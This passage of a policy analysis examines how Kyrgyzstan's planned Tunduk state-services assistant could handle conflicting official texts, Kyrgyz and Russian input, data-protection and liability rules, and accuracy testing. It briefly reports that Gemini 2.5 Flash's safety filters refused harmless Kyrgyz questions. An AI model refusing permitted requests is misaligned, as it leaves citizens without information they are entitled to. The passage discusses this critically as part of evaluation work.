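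Even the date of a text can be hard to establish. The land agency's published description leaves the date and number of the order blank. The staff procedure gives them (22 October 2025, No. 10-1/283) but leaves its own date and number blank.

A planned reform could make the descriptions easier to use. The law currently requires up to 18 items in each, and the land agency's text has 18, including toilets, ramps and staff name badges. A draft law would cut the list to eight, according to mts.kg's *Government Services in Kyrgyzstan Aim to Simplify and Partially Outsource*. The assistant would then have less irrelevant text to search. However, the shorter list still includes the procedure for setting a price, but not the price itself, so the assistant would still need the price lists.

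It is less clear who would catch mistakes in the register. For years an interdepartmental commission had to approve changes to it. At least half the commission's members came from civil society and business, and it heard complaints when agencies refused to make a change. In 2023 the Ministry of Justice proposed abolishing the commission as red tape, which the legal clinic Adilet (2023) opposed. Without such a body, the assistant's users may be the most likely to catch errors, if Kyzmat lets them report mistakes from the chat.

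### When two official texts disagree

The land agency's service description and staff procedure already differ on the mother's certificate. The description allows 10 minutes for producing it, and the procedure allows 30 minutes for the whole service. The description also requires her to bring a payment receipt, but in the procedure the clerk writes out the bill only after checking her papers.

A search is likely to find both passages, since both fit the question. The model may then use either one, so it might give two parents different answers on the same day. Instructing the model to "use the official text" doesn't solve this when both passages are official.

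Kyzmat needs a rule for which source to follow when the staff procedure and the service description differ. The procedure has to conform to the description, which suggests that Kyzmat should follow the description. The choice hardly matters for time limits, because a parent who allows half an hour and waits ten minutes has lost nothing. It matters more for documents, because the description forbids staff to demand papers that aren't on its list. If Kyzmat added an extra document to be safe, it would send people to collect something the office has no right to ask for.

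A person should settle the conflict when creating the record, rather than leaving the model to settle it in each conversation. Kyzmat can ask the agency which text is right, and the agency has a reason to reply, because its officials are personally responsible for informing applicants correctly and completely. In the meantime, if the mother has to go to the counter, the assistant can tell her to allow half an hour and ask the clerk for the bill.

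## Making it work in Kyrgyz and Russian

The assistant has to work in both Kyrgyz, the state language, and Russian, an official language. A mother who needs proof that her son owns no real estate may ask for it in either language or switch between them mid-sentence. According to *Empire Amplifier* (2026), adults in Bishkek frequently mix the two, while many children speak only Russian, even when someone addresses them in Kyrgyz. The assistant is more likely to make mistakes in Kyrgyz than in Russian, because language models are trained on an enormous amount of Russian text.

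### How a question reaches the wrong service

Kyrgyz speakers build long words by adding endings. *Үй* means "house", and the single word *үйүмө* means "to my house". A plain keyword search for one form misses the other. A programmer could match only the first letters, but *үй* is also the start of *үй-бүлө*, "family", so a question about a house might bring up family benefits.

Official texts may also use a different word, such as *турак жай*, "dwelling". Vector search can connect the two terms, but only if the model that produces the vectors was trained on enough Kyrgyz text to represent them as close in meaning.

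Another problem is that people without a Kyrgyz keyboard often replace the three Kyrgyz letters that Russian lacks (ң, ү and ө) with the nearest Russian letters. *Үй* ("house") then becomes *уй* ("cow"). The Tunduk app has a service that shows a citizen's registered livestock, so someone who asks whether her house is registered could get an answer about cattle.

Mixed speech is hard even to detect. *Loanword or Switch?* (Savelyev, 2026) examines social media text in Kazakh, a close relative of Kyrgyz. "Курьер молодец, уақытында әкелді" ("the courier did great, he delivered on time") is a real switch, from Russian to Kazakh after the comma. "Качествосы жақсы, арзан" ("the quality is good, it's cheap") is ordinary Kazakh that contains a Russian noun with a Kazakh ending. Savelyev's first rule, which looked for letters specific to each language, labelled almost any Kazakh sentence as mixed.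 A better filter kept only 4.9% of 331,468 documents.

A program that identifies a language by its letters can just as easily make the opposite error and mistake Kyrgyz for Russian. *Справка керек* ("I need a certificate") is a Russian noun followed by a Kyrgyz word, but every letter in it is also in the Russian alphabet, so the program would reply in Russian.

Kyzmat can avoid much of this by not relying on language detection. The assistant could search both the Kyrgyz and Russian texts for every question and answer in the language the user has selected in the app. The everyday names that Kyzmat adds to each service description could include common misspellings, such as *уй*.

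### Why models know less Kyrgyz

ISSAI (2026), an AI institute in Kazakhstan, reports that English makes up nearly half of public web content and Kazakh 0.035%. Kyrgyz has fewer speakers than Kazakh, so its share is probably smaller.

*KyrText* (Chubakov, 2026) reports that much of the text labeled as Kyrgyz in the standard web collections that developers train on is in other languages, mostly Kazakh, because language-detection software confuses the two. This may affect what models write. In tests on eight Turkic languages for *TUMLU* (2025), models usually picked the right answer to a multiple-choice question but wrote it in a similar language with more training text. Kyrgyz wasn't among the eight, but a Kyrgyz user could plausibly get a reply in something close to Kazakh, which she might understand but which would give her good reason to question who runs the service.

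Chubakov collected a cleaner set of 680.5 million Kyrgyz words. About 230 million come from court documents and legislation, which are useful because they contain the official vocabulary of service descriptions.

He also measured how programs split Kyrgyz words into the short pieces that models process. An older multilingual model, mBERT, splits an average word of legislation into about three pieces, while a splitter he trained on Kyrgyz averages 1.36. More pieces make each answer slower and usually more expensive. The splits may also fall in the middle of an ending, which makes it harder for a model to link forms of the same word, such as *үй* and *үйүмө*.

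### What the benchmarks show

The best measurements come from *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, July 2026), which tested 26 models. One part has 7,977 questions on school subjects and medicine from Kyrgyzstan's national testing programme. Another has 400 four-option reading questions, each about a Kyrgyz passage of two to five sentences. Native speakers wrote these from news, literature, Wikipedia and school mathematics. The researchers also translated four well-known English tests and corrected the translations by hand.

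They ran 12 of the models, all ones they reached through online services, on a smaller set with 100 questions per subject. These are some of the scores, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Reading a given passage | School subjects and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94.75% | 66.78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.50% | 59.56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 90.00% | 64.00% |
| GigaChat-2 Max | 85.25% | 57.33% |
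| GPT-5 Mini | 83.25% | 50.11% |

The difference between the columns favours the Tunduk assistant, because retrieval gives the model the official text, which makes its task more like the reading test than the exam. Still, the best model got 21 of the 400 reading questions wrong. A service description is far longer than five sentences and users won't offer four answers to choose from, so the error rate in practice could well be higher. However, these are 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better.

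The researchers compared performance in Kyrgyz and English only for smaller models. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 86.7% of yes/no questions about a passage correctly in English and 75.5% in Kyrgyz. Across the five task types available in both languages, Qwen3-8B averaged 67.7% in English and about 47% in Kyrgyz. Part of that larger gap comes from the tests, because the exam questions differ between the languages and one translated test lost its natural phrasing.

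The study didn't test the models in Russian, which is the comparison that matters most for Kyzmat. It should be easy to make, since Kyrgyzstan runs the national test in both languages. Anyone with access to the Russian test papers could ask the same models matching questions and see how much worse their answers would be for a Kyrgyz speaker.

### Foreign, open or translated

Kyzmat hasn't named the model it will use. A leading foreign model, reached over the internet, would probably give the best Kyrgyz, and Kyzmat could start without buying hardware. But users' questions would leave the country, which raises legal issues, and the supplier could change or withdraw the model. The model's safety filters could also block harmless questions. Turatali and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused such questions in Kyrgyz, which lowered its scores. If a filter blocked a question about a narcologist's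 certificate, the citizen wouldn't know why.

The state could instead keep the questions in the country by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that others can run it on their own computers. One such model, DeepSeek V3.2, made 40 errors on the reading test, nearly twice as many as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which made 21.

A model of that size also needs expensive servers. Qwen3-8B can run on a single good graphics card, but it answered only 71.8% of the reading questions correctly, or 81.8% with worked examples. Both scores are too low for a program that writes answers about deadlines. Worked examples also don't help every model. They cut Claude 4.5 Haiku's reading score from 91% to 70.5%, so Kyzmat would have to test its prompts in Kyrgyz rather than assume that what works in English will work in Kyrgyz.

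Local developers can improve smaller models for the search step. Chubakov trained several existing models further on his Kyrgyz texts, using single consumer graphics cards for about 230 hours in all. These models can classify and compare texts but don't write answers. The best model's score on yes/no questions rose from 72% to 79%, though the original model's scores had varied a lot between runs. Three of the four models he trained this way got better at most tasks but worse at recognising that two sentences mean the same thing, which is close to what a search for the right service requires.

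The assistant could also translate a Kyrgyz question into Russian, which the model knows well, have the model work in Russian, and translate the answer back. But an error in the first translation would carry through to the answer, and translation systems face the same shortage of Kyrgyz text. Turatali and colleagues cite a review of a public English–Kyrgyz collection for training such systems, in which only about a third of the sampled sentence pairs were good enough to use.

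Sentences that mix Kyrgyz and Russian add to the difficulty. *Low-resource Machine Translation for Code-switched Kazakh-Russian Language Pair* (2025) gives the example "Мен пошел домой" ("I went home"), a Kazakh pronoun followed by Russian. *Мен* is also Kyrgyz for "I", so a Kyrgyz speaker could type the same sentence. A translator that expects pure Kyrgyz may mishandle the words that are already in Russian.

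Translating back into Kyrgyz is the riskier step, because it can turn an official term into a near-synonym that no clerk uses. Kyzmat can skip this step if each service record lists the documents and conditions in both languages. It can then find the service through Russian and show the agency's own Kyrgyz text.

### The national model and what exists so far

In April 2026 the minister of digital development said that Kyrgyzstan was launching an AI Supercluster, a high-performance computing project, and developing a Kyrgyz Multilingual Foundation Model that would understand the language and culture. He also promised AI assistants for every citizen. He described work in progress, although the headline of Kabar's *Kyrgyzstan launches AI supercluster, creates its own language model* (2026) suggests it is finished. The article gives no size, supplier, cost or completion date. A National Artificial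 Intelligence Center is also planned. A deputy minister said construction would begin in 2026 under an investment agreement, according to 24.kg's *National Artificial Intelligence Center to be established in Kyrgyzstan* (2026).

Kazakhstan is much further along. Its national platform has three national AI models and two supercomputers on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest, according to NITEC's *National Artificial Intelligence Platform*. Kyrgyzstan might one day rent computing capacity from a neighbour. On 3 December 2026, analysts in Astana proposed a common market for computing among Turkic states, including Kyrgyzstan, but The Times of Central Asia's *AI Development* describes it as a possible framework, not agreed policy.

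Kyrgyzstan already has a working language model from a private company, AIRUN. When it launched in October 2025, the developers said they had trained it on nearly 59 million words, according to Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan has introduced its first world-class national language model, AiRUN* (2025). They reported scores of 90.54% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and 67.57% on HellaSwag (choosing how a story continues). The launch announcement ranked it first in the world for Kyrgyz.

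That ranking now looks doubtful. In the July 2026 paper, which didn't include AIRUN, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 95% on a Kyrgyz BoolQ and 77% on a Kyrgyz HellaSwag, though the comparison is rough because the questions may not have been the same. AIRUN's chief executive, Chingiz Arziev, has since claimed more narrowly that AIRUN beats major open-source models on the company's internal benchmarks (*AIRUN CEO Chingiz Arziev on Building Kyrgyzstan's Sovereign AI*, The Times of Central Asia, 2026). He also said that computing power remains hard to get and that a four-year plan includes building graphics-processor infrastructure inside the country.

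AIRUN's most relevant product for Tunduk is the assistant it put on the website of the 2026 World Nomad Games in August. Visitors could ask in Kyrgyz, Russian or English where and when events took place, how to reach a venue and what tickets cost, according to K-News' *На сайте Всемирных Игр Кочевников 2026 заработал ИИ-помощник AIRUN* (2026). Ten months earlier, the company had still been preparing its three-language mode. Like questions about passports, these are practical questions with answers in a limited set of official texts, though the stakes were lower. The announcement shows that a local company can offer the public an assistant in three languages, but it gives no figures on how often the answers were right.

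A national model would give the state control, and its developers could teach it the terms Kyrgyz agencies use. Arziev argues that national data should stay in the country and that languages absent from digital platforms lose influence. These are reasonable grounds for building a national model but weaker grounds for delaying the Tunduk assistant, since nobody has published a date for the state's model.

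The choice of model also matters less if Kyzmat displays fees and documents directly from its records, because the model then writes few of the answers itself, as in Tlaxcala. Kyzmat could test AIRUN and the best foreign and open-weight models on several hundred real Tunduk questions, in both languages and mixed, and start with the legally permitted model that makes the fewest serious mistakes. If it keeps the records separate from the model, it can switch when a better model appears.

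### Speaking instead of typing

Voice would help people who read slowly or rarely type, and it would remove the missing-letter problem, because *үй* and *уй* sound different. The assistant would need two more programs, one to turn the user's speech into text and one to read the answer aloud.

Kyrgyz companies have built both. In the parliament's AIRUN Kairyluu system, a citizen describes a problem aloud in Kyrgyz and the software turns it into a formatted official appeal, Arziev said. That is arguably harder than answering a question about which documents a passport requires. Dialects may still be a weakness, since AIRUN was still working on support for them when it launched its model. A Tunduk assistant would have to understand callers from Osh as well as Bishkek.

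NineNineSix, a start-up founded in 2025, makes the second kind of program. According to Abdyldaev (2026) in *Kyrgyzstan's NineNineSix Takes On Global AI Voice Market*, the team chose Kyrgyz for its first voice because it thought the language relatively complex and expected others to be easier afterwards. The listed price is $5 per million characters, so reading out a 500-character answer would cost a quarter of a cent. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan presents world-class AI development* reports a claim that the company's speech model is up to ten times cheaper than leading services, including Google's, but Abdyldaev notes that some of Google's models cost less. Either way, price is unlikely to stop Kyzmat from adding speech.

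Before answering aloud, the assistant should repeat the request ("you need proof that your son owns no property?"), because a user who can't read the screen has no other way to notice that it misheard her. Few people can remember six documents after hearing them once, so the assistant should also leave the list on the screen, where the user can show it to a relative or a clerk.

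## Handling personal data and answering for mistakes under Kyrgyz law

Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code has rules on both personal data and mistakes, and they apply whichever model Kyzmat picks. For example, a grandmother who is raising a boy while his parents work in Russia will probably mention this to the assistant, so her message will contain information about four people. If the assistant answers her wrongly, the message is also evidence of what she asked.

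Parliament adopted the Code on 18 June 2025, according to 24.kg's *President of Kyrgyzstan Sadyr Japarov signs Digital Code*. Akchabar's *The President signed the Digital Code* (2025) reported that it was to take effect six months after the president signed it, which means around the beginning of February 2026. The rules should therefore have been in force for about nine months when Kyzmat announced the assistant.

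### What the Code requires

The Code combines five earlier laws, including the 2008 law on personal information. Article 4 gives it priority over other legal acts that conflict with it, according to *Цифровой кодекс: Новые грани регулирования*, training slides on the website of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. If an agency's internal instruction let staff share citizens' chats more freely than the Code does, the Code would override it. The slides are a summary, so anyone preparing a claim would still need to read the articles themselves. The official note on the 2023 draft places personal data in chapter 11, state digital services in chapter 18 and AI systems in chapter 23, though the numbering may have changed before adoption.

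The draft listed four kinds of "digital technological system" that the state regulates: telecommunications networks, radio equipment, state and municipal systems, and AI systems. The Tunduk assistant would presumably count as both a state system and an AI system.

According to the slides, anyone may generally develop and use AI in Kyrgyzstan without restriction. However, the Code bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights and puts extra duties on high-risk ones. Some other systems must disclose that they use AI when they deal with people. This disclosure duty almost certainly covers a chat assistant, and Kyzmat can meet it with one line above the chat. If Kyzmat adds voice, the assistant will have to say the line aloud.

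A Cabinet resolution based on the Code also requires every owner of an AI system, public or private, to assess the system's safety at all stages of its life, according to 24.kg's *Cabinet approves requirements for safety and quality of AI systems*. Kyzmat would therefore need an assessment even for an assistant that only gives directions, and probably a new one whenever it changes the model.

The owner decides whether the assistant is high-risk by considering whether using AI increases the risk to life and health, constitutional rights, public safety, economic stability or the environment. Kyzmat could reasonably conclude that listing the documents for a passport increases none of these risks. But an assistant that wrongly tells a widow she isn't entitled to a benefit could cost her money she lives on. Комарова reports in *In Kyrgyzstan, the Digital Code was adopted* that the digital ministry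 counted 191 public services launched through Tunduk in its review of 2025. The harm from a wrong answer varies so much between services that Kyzmat would do better to assess them one by one.

The owner of a high-risk system has to run a risk management system and publish technical documentation. According to the slides, it must also publish its test results. Kyzmat can avoid this work by deciding that its assistant isn't high-risk, so it has an incentive to do so. Publishing its reasoning would take fairly little work and could reassure people, because a lawyer or a journalist could then challenge it.

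### What would change if it filed applications

If the assistant also filed applications, it would be much harder to argue that it isn't high-risk, given the harm that a mistake in a passport or the property register can do.

The Code's rule on automated decisions could also start to apply. It covers data processing that creates, changes or ends a legal relationship without human involvement. The person concerned can demand that the automated process stop and that a human review the result. This right does little for users of an assistant that only gives guidance, because a list of documents doesn't change anyone's legal position. It would matter if the assistant submitted an application for a benefit and the agency's software rejected it without an official looking at it.

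A digital record has the force of a signed paper if the person's identifier in it clearly shows that she agreed to its contents or had read them. If the assistant fills in twelve fields and the approval screen shows only four, she could plausibly argue that she never agreed to the other eight, and the agency would have an application that might not be valid. Kyzmat would need to show her every field and keep a copy of the screen she approved.

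### What happens to the questions people type

No Kyrgyz official has publicly explained what will happen to the questions people type into the Tunduk assistant. The Code limits what Kyzmat can do with them but leaves it several choices.

People will reveal more than the assistant needs. Someone who asks about a narcologist's certificate may be disclosing something about her health, and someone who asks about alimony usually reveals a separation. The Code forbids collecting data beyond the purpose of the processing, but Kyzmat can't stop people from typing it. An ordinary program can remove passport numbers before the text reaches the model, because they follow a fixed format, but it can't reliably remove personal details written in ordinary sentences, such as "my son-in-law is in prison".

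Users of the app are also logged in, so Kyzmat could link every question to a name even if the assistant never opened a record. Kyzmat doesn't need to make that link, because the app could send the model the question without the user's identity. This would greatly reduce the harm if the questions leaked.

It is also unclear whether the assistant will see users' Tunduk records. Kyzmat's description doesn't require it, but Kyrgyzstan's tax assistant, AiSalyk, offers a precedent. In a user's personal account, it can use the available tax information about the user's business, according to K-News' *В Кыргызстане запустили AiSalyk* (2026). The minister of digital development also appears to want the state to use information it already has. He told a regional meeting in April 2026 that the government he was building "doesn't ask for information, but solves problems", Kabar reported.

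Under the Code, an agency providing a state service can generally process personal data without consent, on the basis of its public duties, as long as it doesn't process more than it needs. Under that limit, the assistant would have no good reason to open a citizen's file to answer "which documents do I need for a passport?", but it would have one if she asked when her own passport expires. An assistant that files applications would have a stronger reason, because citizens have the right not to supply data that the state already holds.

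If Kyzmat uses a foreign model over the internet, the questions will be processed abroad. According to the note on the draft, the personal data chapter sets the grounds and procedure for such transfers. The foreign supplier would probably be a "processor", someone who handles data on the owner's behalf. A processor that discovers a security incident must tell the owner of the records within 48 hours, and the owner must tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. Kyzmat would have to write the 48-hour deadline into its contract, since a large foreign company is unlikely to know Kyrgyz law.

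Deleting chats the same day protects privacy best, but it destroys the proof of a wrong answer. Kyzmat could keep a short record of each answer, with the date, the service and the version of the official text it was based on, and let the user save a copy. It could then delete the full conversation after a few weeks.

People will have to read some conversations to find and correct errors. Officials haven't said who would read them, or whether the police or other agencies could get access. The draft gave citizens the right to see their data and find out how it is processed. Kyzmat could make that right easy to use by showing users each time someone opened their chats, as Kazakhstan's app does for requests for personal data.

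The last question is whether anyone may train a model on the chats. There will be strong pressure to allow it, because developers lack real questions in mixed Kyrgyz and Russian, and the chats would supply thousands. Training looks like a separate purpose from answering a user's question about, say, a birth certificate. But the Code allows processing without consent once the owner has removed everything that identifies a person directly or indirectly. That is difficult for a chat about a family in a small village, because a relative might recognise the story even without the names. Asking users for permission would be safer, and enough of them would probably agree.

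### A missing document and a missed deadline

Suppose the grandmother has until the end of the month to give a housing programme a certificate that the boy owns no real estate. The assistant should pass her to a member of staff, but instead it tells her to bring the form, the receipt and her identity card, and leaves out the proof that she can act for the boy. The clerk turns her away. The boy's parents in Russia need two weeks to arrange a power of attorney, and by then the deadline has passed.

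Her most urgent step is to show the housing programme the assistant's answer and ask it to accept the certificate late, because nothing else is likely to help her in time.

According to the slides, she can also complain about the service through the official website or app to the regulator of the national digital ecosystem, the Code's term for the shared system of state services. The regulator notifies the providers within three working days and has 14 working days to consider the complaint. If it finds a violation, it issues a binding order, and the provider has five working days to fix the problem. The process could take nearly four weeks. The order may well correct the assistant for later users, but it won't put her family back in the housing programme.

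A weakness of this route is that the same regulator also maintains the state services app and website and operates the facility where new services are tested before launch. It could end up judging a complaint about an answer given in an app it runs itself. The Code sets out the regulator's powers but leaves the Cabinet to choose the body, so the Cabinet could still give complaints to someone else.

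After that she can go to court where the provider is located. If the provider is in Bishkek and she lives in a village near Osh, this may cost her more than she could win. The Code gives people a basis for claims against providers and owners, including claims for damages, and Kyrgyz civil law separately makes the state liable for harm caused by unlawful acts of state bodies. The law therefore gives her a remedy, but she would have to prove that the assistant gave the wrong answer, that she relied on it and that it caused her loss. She could easily prove the wasted bus fare, but proving the loss of the place would be much harder because the programme might have turned the family down anyway.

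It is less obvious whom she should claim against. If the land agency's service description left out the document, the agency is the natural target. If the description was right and the assistant dropped a line from it, the responsibility should fall on whoever provides the assistant. That may be Kyzmat, which announced it, or the company Tunduk OJSC. Kabar reported that the company announced a new service in the app in October 2026 that gives people information about their own vehicles, and that about two weeks later Kyzmat announced meetings to introduce people to the public service centres' services in the same app. An ordinary user cannot tell from these announcements who is responsible for an answer.

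The Code requires the state to enter each new digital service in a register, and creating a service includes describing its provider. Kyzmat could therefore show the registered provider's name at the bottom of the chat, next to a button for complaints. The grandmother's claim should not involve the model's supplier. If Kyzmat thinks the supplier is to blame, it can recover the money under their contract.

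### How a Canadian tribunal handled a chatbot's mistake

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page on the airline's website, which said the airline didn't give the reduction after the trip. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

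Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, and in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. It ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

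The decision doesn't bind other courts even in Canada, let alone in Kyrgyzstan. It rests on negligent misrepresentation, a rule from English-style case law that makes someone who carelessly gives false information pay for the resulting loss. Moffatt was also a paying customer whose loss was the difference between two fares, whereas the grandmother is dealing with the state and her loss is hard to value in money.

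The Canadian tribunal's reasoning about the two pages is more useful. Kyzmat will probably add a warning that answers may contain mistakes and link to the official text. If a Kyrgyz judge reasoned as the tribunal did, neither the warning nor the link would shift responsibility to the user. The case for holding the provider responsible is arguably stronger in Kyrgyzstan, because the state has required many people to use the app, whereas Moffatt could have chosen another airline.

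### The debate over rules

Discussion of AI regulation in Kyrgyzstan was picking up in October 2026, according to Azattyk's *Жаш-кары үйрөнгөн жасалма интеллект* (2026). By contrast, the article reports, Kazakhstan's government has a special ministry and its parliament has passed laws on AI.

Later that month Piret Hirv, who heads the centre for AI and data governance at Estonia's e-Governance Academy, spoke to Kabar during a forum for the fifth anniversary of Kyrgyzstan's data protection agency. She said Estonia uses AI in some of its digital services, but people still oversee the decisions because those decisions affect people's lives. "Responsibility falls on a person, not on a machine or an algorithm," she said. She also argued that the state has to build safe systems and be open about how it uses citizens' data, rather than leave them to look after their own safety online.

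Her argument applies better to filing than to guidance, because an official can review a benefit decision before it takes effect, but nobody can check every chat answer before the user sees it. For the Tunduk assistant, human oversight would have to mean staff checking the official texts it draws on, taking over difficult cases and reading complaints.

The Code's approach to AI starts from the European one but leaves out procedures and institutions that its designers considered too complex and likely to slow development, according to the slides. It doesn't require certification for most AI systems, and it encourages their owners to form associations that write their own standards. While the Code was still a draft, Natalia Malyarchuk, a specialist in public administration, said that companies would regulate themselves and propose a framework to the regulator, according to Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan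 is opting for digital market self-regulation* (2024). A World Bank blog post also recommends rules that promote self-regulation while ensuring that people use AI ethically.

That is a reasonable argument for start-ups, which may not survive a year of paperwork and lose customers if their product is bad. It is much weaker for the Tunduk assistant, because many of its users can't switch to a competing app and Kyzmat won't go out of business if the answers are poor. The duties that matter most to these users would also delay the launch very little, since telling people that they are talking to an AI, naming the provider and saying how long the chats are kept would take a few days' work. The heavier duties, such as publishing test results, would take more work, but they apply only if Kyzmat decides that the assistant is high-risk.

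In his April speech, the minister of digital development said the government was also creating an AI Ethics and Certification Center to make sure that technologies are safe and transparent. This is in tension with the Code's approach, which the slides present as needing no new state bodies, but the two are compatible if the centre's certificates are voluntary. The minister gave no opening date and didn't say whether the centre would examine the state's own systems. If it does, the Tunduk assistant would be a sensible first candidate, provided that the centre doesn't answer to the people who built the assistant.

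The Code also lets the president approve a temporary exemption from some legal duties so that developers can test an innovation in real conditions, for up to three years under the draft. Kyzmat doesn't need an exemption to give guidance, which the ordinary rules already permit. One might be useful later for a trial in which Kyzmat files a few low-risk applications. The trial should keep the complaint procedure and the right to human review, because the people in it would be the most likely to need them.

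## Testing the answers before and after launch

Kyzmat hasn't published a plan for testing the assistant. The basic method is to ask it questions to which the testers already have the right answers, and count the mistakes. Most of the work goes into choosing the questions and deciding what counts as a mistake.

### Collecting questions and writing the answers

Kyzmat could ask clerks at half a dozen public service centres, in Bishkek and in smaller towns, to spend two weeks writing down each visitor's first sentence, in the visitor's own language and without names. These sentences are probably the closest thing to what people will type in the app.

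If Kyzmat kept only the most common questions, most of them would probably be about certificates, where mistakes do little harm. It should add a second group of questions about benefits, property and deadlines, and report that group's results separately.

Staff should then write the correct answer to each question from the official texts rather than from memory, covering the service, the documents and the fee. In 2025 Canadian auditors phoned the national tax agency's contact centres 167 times with general questions, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Agents' answers were accurate 56% of the time on benefits and 17% on individual taxes. Passports are simpler than tax, but two clerks should still write each answer separately. If they disagree, the responsible agency can decide, and it may find that its own texts conflict.

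Native speakers should write each question in Kyrgyz, in Russian and in a mix of the two. Some of the Kyrgyz versions should use Russian letters in place of the Kyrgyz letters that a Russian keyboard lacks, as people do when they type on one. Testers should also ask each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

Kyzmat should withhold about half the test questions from the developers until the final test. Developers fix the mistakes they can see, so the assistant will do better on questions they have worked with than on questions from the public.

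### Scoring the service, the documents and the fee

The numbers in the next few paragraphs are illustrations, except where they come from Canada.

Suppose the assistant picks the right service for 95% of questions and, when it does, lists all the right documents 90% of the time. Then 85.5% of its answers have the right service and documents (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855). If the fee is also right in 95% of those, about 81% of answers get all three right. Kyzmat could truthfully advertise this assistant as "95% accurate" at finding services, although nearly one answer in five would contain a mistake.

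An incomplete answer is easy to miss because everything it lists is correct. Canada's tax agency had rated every business-tax call in one sample accurate and complete. When auditors reviewed the sample, they found 90% of the calls accurate but only 50% complete. Testers of the Tunduk assistant should therefore check for every document in the written answer, rather than judge whether the reply sounds right.

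They also need to count serious errors separately. A workable rule is to count an error as serious if the user could lose money or a right, or miss a deadline, and probably wouldn't find out in time.

| Error | What probably happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an old fee for a certificate in the app | The parent sees the right fee when she pays | Minor |
| Offers the address certificate instead of the property one | The parent wastes a fee and a trip | Minor, unless a deadline is close |
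| Leaves out a grandmother's proof that she can act for the child | The clerk turns her away and she may miss a deadline | Serious |
| Tells a widow that she isn't entitled to a benefit | She never applies | Serious |

Perhaps one in five test questions should be ones the assistant ought to decline or pass to staff, such as questions about a municipal service, a disputed guardianship or a benefit that doesn't exist. Even Cruz Degante's carefully designed assistant often failed to decline such questions. Testers must also count how often the Tunduk assistant declines questions it could have answered, because an assistant that declined everything would never give a wrong answer.

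### How much 200 questions can show

Suppose 10 answers out of 200 are wrong. The error rate is 5%, but another 200 questions from the same centres might produce six errors, or 15. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. For an observed rate *p*, *n* questions and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

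With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, the interval is about 2.7% to 9%. A test of this size would produce five or six errors on average if the true rate were 2.7%, making ten unusually many, and 18 if it were 9%, making ten unusually few. Kyzmat would have to ask four times as many questions to halve the uncertainty, since 40 errors in 800 questions give an interval of 3.7% to 6.7%.

A test can find no serious errors even if the assistant sometimes makes them. If testers find none in 200 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (roughly three divided by the number of questions). At 10,000 questions a month, serious errors could then affect up to 150 people a month.

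Very small tests show almost nothing about a chatbot's accuracy. The Canadian auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, and it answered two accurately. The confidence interval for that result runs from about 10% to 70%. The agency had once measured Charlie's accuracy at 70%, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). That figure is near the top of the interval, so the auditors' test barely contradicts it.

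Asking the same questions in both languages makes the comparison much stronger. Suppose the assistant gets 10 of 200 wrong in Russian and 18 of 200 wrong in Kyrgyz. If it were equally good in both languages and the two sets of questions were unrelated, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten. Now suppose the questions match, and the assistant fails eight in both languages, two only in Russian and ten only in Kyrgyz. The eight shared failures don't show any difference between the languages. But if the assistant were equally good in both, the other 12 would split as unevenly as ten to two only about 4% of the time, so Kyzmat would have good reason to suspect a problem with Kyrgyz.

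### Kazakhstan's scores and the case for testing in two languages

Kazakhstan used its service-centre staff in much this way. According to Astana Hub, a technology park, Dmitry Mun said that the country's first AI agent for public services was 75% accurate and that staff at the centres submitted hundreds of questions every day to find its weak points. The 75% figure probably dates from before 14 August 2025, when eGov.kz announced the eGov AI assistant in the eGov Mobile app, because the undated article describes the arrival of AI agents in the app as still to come "this year". Newer scores have replaced that figure.

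Slides on Kazakhstan's National AI Platform, shown at a UN telecommunications agency webinar in December 2025, give eGov AI's accuracy in three rounds of tests. It started at 48.2%, rose to 71.7% in the second round and reached 75.3% in the third. The last figure is presumably Mun's 75%. Most of the improvement came early, which is common because developers fix the easiest faults first. The slides don't show whether developers trained the assistant on the test questions, which would have inflated the later scores.

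State employees also checked answers by hand and scored the assistant at 86%. Its Kazakh version scored 84%, with about 400 wrong answers to 2,475 questions. A separate tax assistant on the same platform scored only 60%, so a good average across all subjects could easily hide poor results in one of them.

Ahn points out that the two percentages from the manual tests, though close, can't show whether the assistant works equally well in both languages. The slides give neither the language nor the number of questions behind the 86%. The tests also covered only the assistant's answers, while its successor, eGov GPT, prepares applications.

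In an opinion piece of 30 November 2026, Ahn argues that Kazakhstan should settle the matter before offering eGov GPT to other countries. Kazakhstan has already agreed to transfer other e-government software to Tajikistan, Sierra Leone and Togo as grants, and it rose from 24th to 16th in the 2026 UN E-Government Survey. Ahn says a government considering eGov GPT would want to know how well it serves people in the languages they use, and can't learn that from a ranking or a count of users.

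He proposes that native speakers write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and Russian for every service. Several testers would then put each scenario to the assistant, both typed and spoken, using dedicated accounts in the app and terminals in several service centres. Requests that mix the two languages would form a separate group. Testers would check the answers against official procedures and record whether the assistant guided the visitor correctly and whether it called a consultant when it should have. The government would publish the results.

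The proposal is sound and would not take much staff time. For example, testing 50 services with four scenarios each, in three language groups, typed and spoken, with three testers for each combination, would take 3,600 conversations. At five minutes each, that is 300 hours, or about four days for a team of ten. The weak point is the answer key, since official procedures can conflict, as they do for the Kyrgyz property certificate.

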